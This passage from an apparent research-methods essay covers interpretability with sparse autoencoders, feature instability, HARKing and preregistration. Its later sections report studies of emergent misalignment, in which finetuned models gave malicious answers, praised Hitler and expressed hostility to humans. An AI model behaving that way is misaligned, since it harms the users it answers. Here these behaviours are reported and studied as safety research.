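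Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 seeds on GPT-2 and found more overlap. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Part of the difference may come from dictionary size, since their dictionaries had half as many features and Paulo and Belrose also saw more overlap in smaller dictionaries. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones) and mattered much less for reconstructing the activations. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

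Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to pick up similar information each time but divide it into features differently. A reviewer can therefore be more confident in the information than in any single feature. As a rough guide, rarely active features whose labels describe fragments of spelling are the most likely to disappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed.

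### Width and sparsity

The width of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), meaning its number of features, affects which concepts researchers can report finding. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE lacked this feature and rebuilt activations less accurately on text where it was active.

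Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and sparsity favours this because a blue square then needs one active feature instead of two. To find such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that responded to scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. They concluded that no dictionary size gives the one correct list of features and that the choice of size is subjective.

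The same headlines can produce different hypotheses depending on the size of the dictionary. One team might report that mentions of Einstein attract clicks, while another, using a smaller dictionary, reports that mentions of scientists do. The second claim is broader and probably less surprising.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that language models have a fixed set of basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, features from a small dictionary should survive in larger ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features at a width of 4,096 had matches in every larger dictionary, which still leaves about 30% that depend on the width. They also found broad features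 that disappeared at medium widths and came back at large ones, as their theory predicts. These features no longer disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more active features, so some of the instability in earlier work may come from setting the sparsity too tightly. The result is especially relevant to claims about headlines, because the searches behind such claims usually use vectors for whole texts.

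Width and sparsity may also affect how much of a concept a feature covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 texts on which a feature was active, asked for ten more like them, and checked whether the feature was active on the new ones. In a dictionary of a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B, they examined 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures.

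Suppose a feature is labeled "questions" but responds to only half of all questions, mostly those about health. Its link with clicks may then be a link between health and clicks, which readers couldn't tell from the label.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, attribute lower sensitivity to the number of active features instead of width. They varied the two separately and measured how often rarer features stayed active on paraphrased text. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered this from 0.645 to 0.497, while a fourfold change in width had little effect. Tian and colleagues had found slightly higher sensitivity when more features were active. The studies used different SAE designs, widths and groups of features,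 so both could be right. Because no setting is known to be safe, a team has to measure sensitivity for the feature it wants to announce.

### Random dictionaries with good labels

If labels and scores can't be used to distinguish a stable feature from one that depends on the random seed, they might not separate learned features from random ones either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by preventing parts of the SAE from learning. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In a third, called soft-frozen, each feature direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

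When labels written by a language model were used to predict whether a text would activate a feature, the predictions were correct 90% of the time for a fully trained SAE and 88% of the time for the soft-frozen one. An SAE with completely random directions and the trained SAE both scored 0.70 on a test of whether single features could identify concepts such as sentiment or a person's profession.

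The headline comparison makes random features look better than they are, because most of its figures come from the soft-frozen version. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still take 36% of its squared length from training. That leaves a lot of room to learn, since two unrelated directions in this model have a cosine of about 0.02. The stricter versions did worse. In one SAE design, the fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variation in the activations and the soft-frozen one 79%, but the SAE with random directions explained only 58% and the one with a random encoder 60%. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also reports that, at every layer tested, trained SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs with random directions, while using fewer active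 features.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs, which seems right. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a recognisable concept by luck. A high label score therefore shows that the label describes when a feature is active, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, though the SAEs explained 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. A concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

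### One neuron, three meanings

Even before SAEs became popular, researchers had found that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the text used to study it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they were about characters handling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have given the neuron a confident label that the other two didn't support.

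Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, and in only 14% of sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction. Across four collections, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and resemble each other. Each collection occupies its own part of the space, so the most extreme sentences in a new collection come from a different neighbourhood and show a different pattern.

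SAEs should suffer less from this, because each feature has to help rebuild the activations while only a few features are active. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer some support, reporting that 26% to 59% of features matched across SAEs trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components, an older way of finding directions. Many SAE features still depend on the training data.

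The choice of examples also matters. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for SAE features many times, changing one step of the procedure each time. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. For one common type of score on Pythia-160M, the share was 82% when they paraphrased the label and 75% when they changed the labelling model. It fell to 18% when they drew new examples from the same text and 15% when they changed the text. For most types of score, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw of examples overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict, which is 0.4 features in a pool of 250.

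The labels stayed similar by automatic measures while their scores changed, so this problem is milder than neuron 221's. But labels that are similar by those measures can still imply different hypotheses. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a feature in an image model. Judging from the images that activated it most and least, it seemed to respond to birds' pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose, the tail's prominence, or the bird being in flight. Adding pictures of what changed when the researchers altered a feature improved predictions of its activity in seven of eight settings.

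### How a vague label becomes a surprising hypothesis

A label that fits several readings gives the team one more choice, and the team usually makes it after seeing the outcome. Suppose a feature predicts clicks and a language model labels it "language suggesting uncertainty". The next steps might go like this:

1. The team reads the strongest examples. Some are questions, some contain "may" or "could", some hold back a name, and many mention health.
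2. "Uncertainty" sounds dull, so the team renames the feature "unresolved threats to health".
3. Someone finds a psychological theory about threats and attention.
4. The introduction presents the theory, derives the prediction that unresolved health threats attract clicks, and reports that the data confirm it.

Nobody has tested that prediction. The data showed that the *feature* correlates with clicks, which supported every reading of the label equally, so the novelty came from the choice of reading. If a label has five readings and each has an independent 30% chance of sounding surprising, there is an 83% chance that at least one does.

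Short labels can hide differences between features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The experts had labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns", but their notes on these mentioned algebra, scientific writing and particular positions in a sentence. The figures overstate the ambiguity within one dictionary, because the features came from many layers of two models and a concept can reasonably have a feature in each layer. Still, the notes show that the experts knew their labels left out details.

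The psychologist Norbert Kerr named the fourth step in his paper *HARKing* (1998). The word stands for "hypothesising after the results are known", and means presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as though it had come first. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* distinguishes between making up such a hypothesis, retrieving one in a later literature search, as the team did in step 3, and leaving out hypotheses that failed. Retrieval may be the hardest to spot, because the theory is older than the data.

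A team can go wrong without misreporting anything. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken describe a "garden of forking paths", in which researchers run a single analysis but would have run a different one had the data looked different. If the strongest examples had mostly been about money, this team would have written about financial threats. Its p-value is valid only if it would have tested health threats whatever the data looked like. Because the team ran only one analysis, it believes it has nothing to correct for.

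Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, argues that the twelve harms Kerr attributed to HARKing are misconceived, have other causes, lack evidence, or fail to account for the protection that peer review and open data provide. He has a point when the question is whether a link exists, because readers with the data can check that regardless of when someone thought of it. But if a team reports the events in reverse order, its claim about novelty is false even when the link is real.

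### Limiting the choices

The simplest protection is to repeat the search with other seeds and widths. Three extra seeds give a good indication of a feature's stability if most features are either very stable or very unstable, as they were in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments. A feature with a 95% chance of reappearing will turn up in at least two of the three new dictionaries 99% of the time, and one with a 5% chance will do so less than 1% of the time. The team should also check whether the same *hypothesis* comes back, because a new dictionary may split the concept between two features or merge it with another. Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across seeds, with little loss of accuracy.

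After that, the team should report every analysis it considers reasonable, along with the one it prefers. Most teams can't run all 59,049, because five of the ten choices require training a new SAE, which makes 243 SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each of theirs, so 243 would take four months. Changing one choice at a time takes only 21 analyses and 11 SAEs, which would take five and a half days to train. If 19 of the 21 analyses support the link, readers can be somewhat more confident in it. If only four do, the team should tell readers which ones. This approach misses problems that appear only when two choices change together, so a team with more computing power could add a random sample of the other combinations.

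Van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring labels on several random draws of examples and reporting how well the scores agree. Their checklist of details to report also includes the text collection, the way examples were chosen, the number of draws and the version of the labelling model.

Labels should come from people who don't know the outcome. Labellers should see texts on which the feature is high and texts on which it is low, but not the click figures, the direction of the link or the reason for picking the feature. Mixing in features that don't predict clicks stops labellers from assuming that every feature is important. A language model can write the labels if its prompt doesn't mention clicks, but the person who edits them could still introduce bias. The team should therefore finalize the wording before anyone compares labels with outcomes. Two labellers working separately are better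 than one, because if one writes "questions" and the other writes "health advice", the team can see that the feature is ambiguous.

An expert who knows the outcome may notice something that blinded labellers miss. The team can keep the expert's interpretation as a second hypothesis, provided it tests that interpretation on new data too.

Each label then has to predict when the feature activates on new examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good way to test this. The researchers used one set of articles for writing labels and another for testing them. One language model wrote the labels and another judged them, then they swapped roles. The judge had to separate up to 50 texts that activated a feature from 50 random ones that didn't. A harder version replaced the random texts with ones that activated another feature with a similar direction.

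The harder version matters most for vague labels. "Uncertainty" may easily separate a feature's texts from random headlines but not from the texts of a neighbouring feature for rumours. McCann proposes scoring this as the share of pairs, one text from each feature, in which the judge rates the right text higher. A label that fits both features equally well gets about 0.5, however well it does against random text. Even this test can miss gaps in a feature. *DECODE* (2026) describes features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead, and warns that checking features one by one doesn't reveal this. Writing new texts that fit the label and counting how many activate the feature should expose at least some of these gaps. Tian and colleagues did something similar with example texts.

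### When one dictionary is enough

A team whose feature appears under only one seed can still argue that a poor feature may lead to a sound hypothesis. This is right if the concept passes a test that does not depend on the dictionary.

For a claim about headlines, the test would have to look like this:

1. The team writes a definition of the concept, with borderline cases, precise enough for a stranger to apply.
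2. It collects headlines that played no part in training the SAE, choosing the feature or writing the label.
3. Annotators mark the concept without seeing the feature's values or the click figures.
4. The team runs one analysis, which it chose beforehand, and includes the obvious rivals, such as whether the headline is about health at all.
5. It reports how many concepts it put through this test, so that readers can correct for false discoveries.

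Scoring the new headlines with the same feature wouldn't be enough, because it would confirm the feature's link with clicks but not show which reading of the feature is correct.

Suppose the concept appears in 10% of headlines and raises clicks by a fifth of a standard deviation. The test then needs about 2,200 headlines for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at p < 0.05, or about 3,400 if the annotators' marks correlate only 0.8 with the correct ones. For a concept that appears in 1% of headlines, it needs about 20,000 even with perfect annotators. Rare concepts depend most on the seed and are also the hardest to confirm without the dictionary.

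Researchers can test claims about a model's behaviour in a similar way by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept and checking whether the model responds differently. This doesn't require any features. A stronger claim is that the model itself treats the concept as a single unit. Prompts can't settle this, because a model with one feature for Einstein and a model that combines "scientist", "German" and "famous" could give the same answers. This claim depends on the dictionary, so if the feature appears under only one seed or at only one width, that is evidence against the claim.

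## Registering an exploration in advance

Several of the safeguards described so far work only if a team makes its choices before it sees the results, and readers usually can't tell whether it did. A preregistration, which is a dated public record of the team's hypotheses or analysis rules, lets them check. Preregistration works best when researchers already have a hypothesis, as in a drug trial. A team that uses an SAE to look for an unknown concept doesn't have one, because it can't describe the concept in advance.

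### What a team can write down

The team can't name the concept, the feature that will lead to it or the direction of the link. But it can register how it will search and what it will accept as a result:

1. The data split. Otherwise the team can redraw the split until a link holds up in both parts.
2. The dictionary, including its width, sparsity, training text and seed.
3. The scoring rule that ranks the features.
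4. The number of features that anyone will inspect.
5. The stopping rule. A team that stops when it finds something exciting will nearly always have something exciting to report.
6. What will count as new. Otherwise the team can narrow its claim until nothing in the literature matches it.
7. The test that a candidate must pass.

Researchers can register the concept in a second registration, after the search and before the test. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar two-step process for machine learning. Before training, researchers register the question, the outcome, the predictors, the data split, the measure of success and the baselines. They then develop their model freely on the training data. Before opening the test data, they register the finished model, any earlier access to the test data and any changes to the first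 plan. In an SAE study, the second registration would contain the labels, a definition of each concept and the predicted directions.

Researchers may look at the data before the first step, but only in ways that don't connect predictors with the outcome. A team could read headlines and check for missing click figures, but not correlate a feature with clicks.

Hofman and colleagues give an example from social media of how much an unregistered choice can matter. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A team that tried both could publish only the first figure.

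Six PhD students tried the form while spending up to 90 minutes predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. The form affected their work. One student had registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the mean, came to prefer the mode, and kept to the plan. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described steps that would reuse the test data. This is weak evidence about the form's benefits because there were only six students and no comparison group, but it suggests that someone outside the team should hold the test data.

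### Giving half the data to someone else

Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, propose a publication process in which an outside custodian divides the data at random and gives the researchers one half. The researchers explore it, take suggestions from colleagues and referees, and submit a paper. Once a journal has accepted the paper, the custodian releases the other half. The researchers then run the agreed analysis on it and publish those results.

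This lets a team test ideas it didn't have at the start, but the smaller samples cost it statistical power. Fafchamps and Labonne compare the design with an ordinary preregistration, in which researchers list m hypotheses and test them on all N observations. If two equal groups differ by δ standard deviations, the chance of finding this effect is

$$\psi \cdot \Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{N/4} - z_{1-\alpha/2m}\right)$$

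Here ψ is the chance that the list includes the right hypothesis, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the cutoff after a Bonferroni correction. With an even split, the hypothesis has to pass in each half:

$$\Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{N/8} - z_{1-\alpha/2}\right) \cdot \Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{N/8} - z_{1-\alpha/2B}\right)$$

where B is the number of hypotheses that passed in the first half. Suppose one of 100 possible effects is real, its size is 0.2 and N is 3,000. A list of ten hypotheses that is sure to include it will detect it more than 99% of the time, and splitting will detect it about 87% of the time. If the list has only an even chance of including the real effect, its power drops to about 50%. A team that needs an SAE to suggest concepts would rarely have even that chance, so splitting usually wins this comparison.

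The team could instead test every feature on all the data with a strict correction. Whether this finds more real features than splitting depends on the data. It found slightly more in the earlier headline example, but *Planning for gold* (2024) reports simulations of matched observational studies in which setting aside 20% of the data for planning gave a power of about 0.24, compared with 0.16 for Bonferroni without splitting.

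Fafchamps and Labonne advise against splitting a sample when it is small and observations are expensive. Goodfire had 81 people in its Oxford data, and half of that would have been too few for either exploring or testing. In such cases it is better to use a separate cohort, as Goodfire did.

Two variants waste less data. In *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017), researchers use each half of the data to form hypotheses that they test on the other half, and they correct for having run two analyses. With an SAE, this would require two teams that don't talk to each other, because anyone who had read labels from one half would bring those ideas to the other. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) lets one team return to exploring after a failed test, provided the team learns only whether each hypothesis passed, not its p-value. This method works for a small number of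 discoveries.

### Reports and logs

In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish the results, whatever they are. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and Chambers and McIntosh (2020) count more than 240 journals that have since adopted it. For SAE research, the main advantage is that searches that find nothing also get published. Without those null results, nobody can estimate how often an SAE leads to a discovery, which is half of what is needed to calculate counterfactual credit.

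Registered reports take a lot of work, and they suit questions with established methods. In *Exploratory Reports*, McIntosh (2017) warns that registering an exploratory study could be "self-defeatingly complex and restrictive in practice". *Cortex* therefore launched a second format, in which authors present their work openly as exploration. They must share their data and may leave out p-values. The format removes much of the temptation to disguise a search as a test of a hypothesis. But it doesn't show how many features a team looked at, and readers can't work that out from the shared data.

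A log can supply the number. Dirnagl (2020), in *Preregistration of exploratory research*, suggests that researchers register a core question and some tentative rules, then record every new result and decision, including failed lines of work. They can still change their plans, and readers can see what they did. Most SAE researchers read features in a browser, so software could write much of the log by recording which feature someone opened, in which dictionary and when. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the registration itself as a time-stamped version in the project's code repository, which takes equally little effort. Since researchers can set those dates themselves, it is safer to deposit a copy with a registry.

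Logging this way takes little effort, but a reviewer may face hundreds of entries and will probably check only the totals. Dirnagl also admits that researchers could log selectively, for instance by opening features on a private copy first.

### Registering after a private look

A team can easily cheat with any of these designs when the headlines and the dictionary are both public. It can download both, find the best features, and then register a search that is certain to find them again.

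If the test uses headlines from next month, a private look barely weakens the evidence for the link, because the team can't have seen those clicks. But the account of the search would be false. Readers would believe that the team inspected 200 features when it had inspected 5,000, and would give the SAE too much credit. Giving the data to a custodian before the team receives it, as Fafchamps and Labonne recommend, protects both the test and the account, but only if the data isn't already public.

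Preregistration has a mixed record in other fields. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, find that researchers often write vague plans and depart from them without telling readers. The one study they cite that looked at preregistration alone found no reduction in practices such as HARKing. Another found that registering prevented hunting for significant results only when researchers had written a specific analysis plan. The evidence for registered reports is much better. In psychology, 44% of them had positive results, compared with 96% of standard articles. Some of that difference may be because researchers choose the format for riskier hypotheses.

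### Does registration get in the way of discovery?

Richter, Kiens and Mackey (2026), in *Prespecified analysis plans are not suitable for exploratory experimental physiology research*, believe that mandatory plans would end exploratory work in their field. Physiologists now routinely measure thousands of molecules at once so that they can choose outcomes and form hypotheses after seeing the results. A search through SAE features works the same way. Richter and colleagues would rather have researchers reproduce a new finding in another cohort.

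Their alternative is close to the two-step design, which also explores first and then tests on new data. They differ in whether anyone writes down the test and counts the candidates. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) shows why the count matters even when every finding has to be reproduced. If researchers test 25 unrelated hypotheses and accept any result with p < 0.05 in both halves of their data, they have a 6% chance of at least one false finding. With 16,384 unrelated features, about 41 would pass.

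Psychologists had the same dispute after a 2018 conference, where Richard Shiffrin argued that most scientific progress comes from unexpected results. *Don't Interfere with my Art*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, replied that a registered plan doesn't stop anyone from analysing the data in other ways, as long as they report what they changed. It also described giving modellers more freedom by shuffling the outcome in their dataset, so they can choose a suitable model without knowing which choice favours their theory. The post conceded that purely exploratory work doesn't urgently need to be registered, but said that researchers who don't register can no longer interpret their p-values.

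The bloggers are right about the rules, but a format can discourage exploration without forbidding it. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, about 7% of participants named discouraging exploratory research as a drawback, and 13% expected it if preregistration became mandatory. These are minorities, but journals could make the problem worse by treating unregistered findings as second-rate. Registration can also limit exploration more directly. A team that stops at 200 features may miss an interesting one at number 201, and a scoring rule chosen in advance may overlook a link that exists only in health stories. The team can still look further and report what it finds as unregistered, but it will need new data to test those findings.

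Another objection is that registration doesn't improve theories. According to *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, how much we can learn from a statistical test depends on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and there is little reason to expect registration to improve that match. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* defends registration on the narrower ground that it separates planned from unplanned analyses, which helps readers decide how confident to be. Both positions are reasonable. If a team registers a label as vague as "uncertainty" and the test succeeds, readers can trust that the team didn't pick the label after seeing the test data, but they still won't know what attracts clicks.

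### Forty-eight questions chosen in advance

Research on emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow narrow finetuning, offers a rare comparison between selected and preregistered test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after the fact, because the answers showed interesting behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those eight questions and 6% on the 48 they had preregistered, so the effect still appeared on the preregistered questions, but at less than a third of the rate.

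Schreiber and Goldstein read the gap as a sign of selection. There are at least three possible causes:

- Luck. Some questions happened to draw bad answers in the first sample and wouldn't do so again.
- Lasting differences that guided the choice. Some questions reliably bring out worse answers, and the researchers noticed them.
- Different subject matter. The two sets might have differed even if nobody had looked at any answers.

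Collecting more answers per question reduces the effect of luck. If the correct rate is 20%, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and one from 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 1.3 points. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reuses all 56 questions, collects 1,000 answers to each for its main evaluation, and has GPT-4o grade them.

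Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment also suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. They finetuned GPT-4o again, once on insecure code and once on secure code, and graded the answers for alignment. On the eight selected questions, the insecure model averaged 84.1 and the secure one 95.7, a gap of about 12 points. On the 48 registered questions, they averaged 83.4 and 89.9, a gap of 6.5. If luck alone had made the selected questions stand out the first time, the two gaps should have been about the same with new models and new answers.

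But the insecure model scored almost the same on both sets. The gap was wider on the selected questions because the secure model did better on them. The researchers may have favoured questions that a normal model answers well, since a malicious answer to those stands out. Or the registered set may have contained more questions that are awkward for any model.

The content of the questions matters, since most of the difference comes from two that asked what the model would wish for and what it would do as ruler of the world. Each showed a gap of about 30 points, while the other six averaged about 7, close to the figure for the registered set. Some questions also seemed to get better answers than others in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), across several misaligned models with the same base, although the pattern varied.

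The training run or the grading also affects the rate. In the new experiment, the insecure model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions only 7.5% of the time, so the rate fell almost as much between experiments as it had between sets of questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein also wrote 240 new prompts and found a smaller effect than on the original eight questions (0.60 standard deviations versus 0.78). They attribute the difference to the new prompts not having been selected. But the new prompts were unfinished sentences, so the format could also explain it. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers could write one pool of questions and split it at random. They would register one part before seeing any answers, pick the most striking questions from the other part after reading the answers, and compare the two sets on new answers.

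### A completed registration

The form below is for an imagined study of headlines and clicks. The team may inspect 200 of the SAE's 16,384 features and put forward five. The Bonferroni cutoff for five tests is 0.01.

The least obvious entry is the minimum activity of 2.5%. Suppose a concept appears in 2.5% of headlines and shifts clicks by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the annotators' marks correlate 0.8 with the correct ones. With 20,000 held-out headlines, the team then has about an 83% chance of confirming the link, and the chance is lower for rarer concepts. But with 32 active features per headline, at most 1,280 features can be active on at least 2.5% of headlines, so the rule excludes at least 92% of the dictionary before the team starts.

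| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which concepts in headlines go with higher or lower click rates? The team names no concept in advance. |
| Earlier access | Two members have read about 300 of the headlines. Nobody on the team has seen the click figures or run this dictionary on these headlines. |
| Data split | 40,000 headlines from one news site. An outside custodian holds the click figures and assigns 20,000 headlines to exploration and 20,000 to the test, at random, keeping headlines for the same story together. |
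| Dictionary | One SAE with 16,384 features, 32 active per headline, seed 1, trained on other news text. Three more seeds serve only to check whether a finding recurs. |
| Scoring rule | Size of the correlation with log click rate in the exploration half, after subtracting each news section's average. Only features active on at least 2.5% of headlines are eligible. The custodian computes the scores. |
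| Inspection | 200 features, made up of the 160 highest scorers and 40 random others from the eligible features, in shuffled order. A feature counts as inspected once anyone on the team reads its label or example texts. Two labellers work separately without scores or click figures. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 200 features or on 30 April, whichever comes first. No replacements for dull or unclear features. |
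| What counts as new | Two people search the record separately and find no public report, dated before this registration, of the same concept with the same direction of link. A synonym counts as the same concept. A report of a broader link doesn't rule a finding out. |
| Choosing the five | After the labels are final, the custodian releases the scores. The team merges overlapping labels, goes down the 160 from the top and takes the first five links that count as new. If fewer qualify, it puts forward fewer. |
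| Second registration | Definitions with borderline cases, predicted directions, annotation instructions and analysis code. The team files these, and outsiders forecast the results, before the custodian releases the held-out click figures. |
| Test | Annotators mark each concept without seeing click figures. A regression predicts log click rate from the concept, news section, headline length and month. A concept passes if p < 0.01 in the predicted direction. The team runs the test once. |
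| Log and changes | Software records who opened which feature and when, and sends the log to the registry every night. The paper lists every departure from this form. |
| Reporting | The team publishes all 200 labels, the links it rejected as already known and the result of every test, even if nothing passes. |

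## Measuring surprise before the answer is revealed

In the registration form above, outsiders forecast the results before the custodian releases the held-out click figures. Researchers rarely collect such forecasts, and more often write "we did not expect this" in the paper after learning the answer.

### What Anthropic expected from a poem

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains one of the more careful statements of this kind. The statement concerns the couplet study from the first section, in which a model chose "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" before starting the second line. The researchers write that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They guessed that the model improvised until the end of the line and only then looked for a rhyme, so they expected to find two parallel paths inside it, one making the last word fit the meaning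 and one making it rhyme.

This is more useful than just saying the result was surprising, because it describes what the researchers would have seen if their guess had been right. The guess was also reasonable. *What's the plan?* (2026) points out that relatively simple programs had already written rhymed verse with some success, so a model might be able to do it with little planning.

But the post appeared after the experiment, so readers have to trust the researchers' memory. It also reports only one team's expectations. *What's the plan?* cites three papers from 2024 that had already found implicit planning in particular models, in which a model prepares for a later word before writing it. The people who wrote those papers might have thought planning in poems was likely, and the post doesn't mention anyone asking them.

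Reported surprise is also subject to selection. *The “scientific surprise” two-step* (2014), a blog post, casts doubt on researchers' claims that the size of an effect shocked them when a smaller effect would not have been publishable. Either they ran a study they expected to fail, or they weren't so shocked. Researchers searching through SAE features, though, can easily report honest shock, because they can write up whichever label surprised them most.

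### A survey with invented results

Before releasing their paper on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues surveyed other researchers who didn't know the results. The respondents read a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, described the survey in posts that *On emergent misalignment* reproduces.

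This design prevents hindsight bias because the respondents did not know the answer when they gave their ratings. Including invented results also helps, since someone who finds everything surprising will rate those as surprising too.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans described the survey as "little" and didn't give the number of respondents or their ratings. Without those figures, a reader can't tell how surprised the respondents were or whether specialists in finetuning were less so. The choice of invented results also matters, because if they were tame, almost any real result would have stood out. The follow-up study *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* cites the survey as demonstrating an alarming gap in researchers' understanding of alignment, which is a lot to conclude from it.

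Still, the survey was useful as soon as the paper came out. When some readers replied that they had expected the result, Evans could answer that researchers asked beforehand had not. Another commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it and was surprised anyway. According to *On emergent misalignment*, he had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways. That was correct, but much less specific than predicting that a model trained on insecure code would praise Hitler. An earlier prediction counts against a claim of surprise only at the prediction's own level of detail.

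The respondents also knew less than the team did when it ran the experiment. Jan Betley, the lead author, explained that the team had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. Those models gave themselves low scores when asked whether they were aligned with human values, so the team checked whether they were. Anyone who had seen those scores had some reason to expect misalignment. A forecast should therefore come with a note of what the forecaster had seen.

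### What experts concluded afterwards

*Nature* later published the work as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, and the peer-review file shows that people who already know a result can disagree about how surprising it is. One referee called the jump from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another described an "unexpected generalisation effect" in the first round of review. In the second round, the same referee found it unsurprising that a narrow dataset could have broad effects, because earlier work had found a single direction in activation space that controls whether a model refuses requests.

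The authors replied that refusing harmful requests differs from volunteering malicious answers to harmless ones. They had also compared their models with models trained to stop refusing, and the two behaved quite differently. That seems a good answer on the science, but we can't tell much from the file about how surprising the result was. The second referee may have changed position because of hindsight, or may have thought harder about the earlier work.

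Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is predictable in another sense. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the finetuning data in the original model's activation space, before any finetuning. Prompts closer to the data drew more evil answers afterwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. (This is for the best layer in each case, though they show that the pattern holds across many layers.)

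The result is strong, but the measure only predicts which prompts will bring out bad behaviour in a model that has already become misaligned. The researchers also devised it more than a year after Betley and colleagues announced the effect, and a result can be predictable from a model's activations even if nobody predicted it.

### The case for collecting forecasts

DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt argue in *Predict science to improve science* (2019) that scientists judge a new result partly by how surprising it is, yet have no systematic way to record what they thought before they saw it. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes the website the three economists built to address this, where researchers post a 5-to-15-minute survey and others predict the results.

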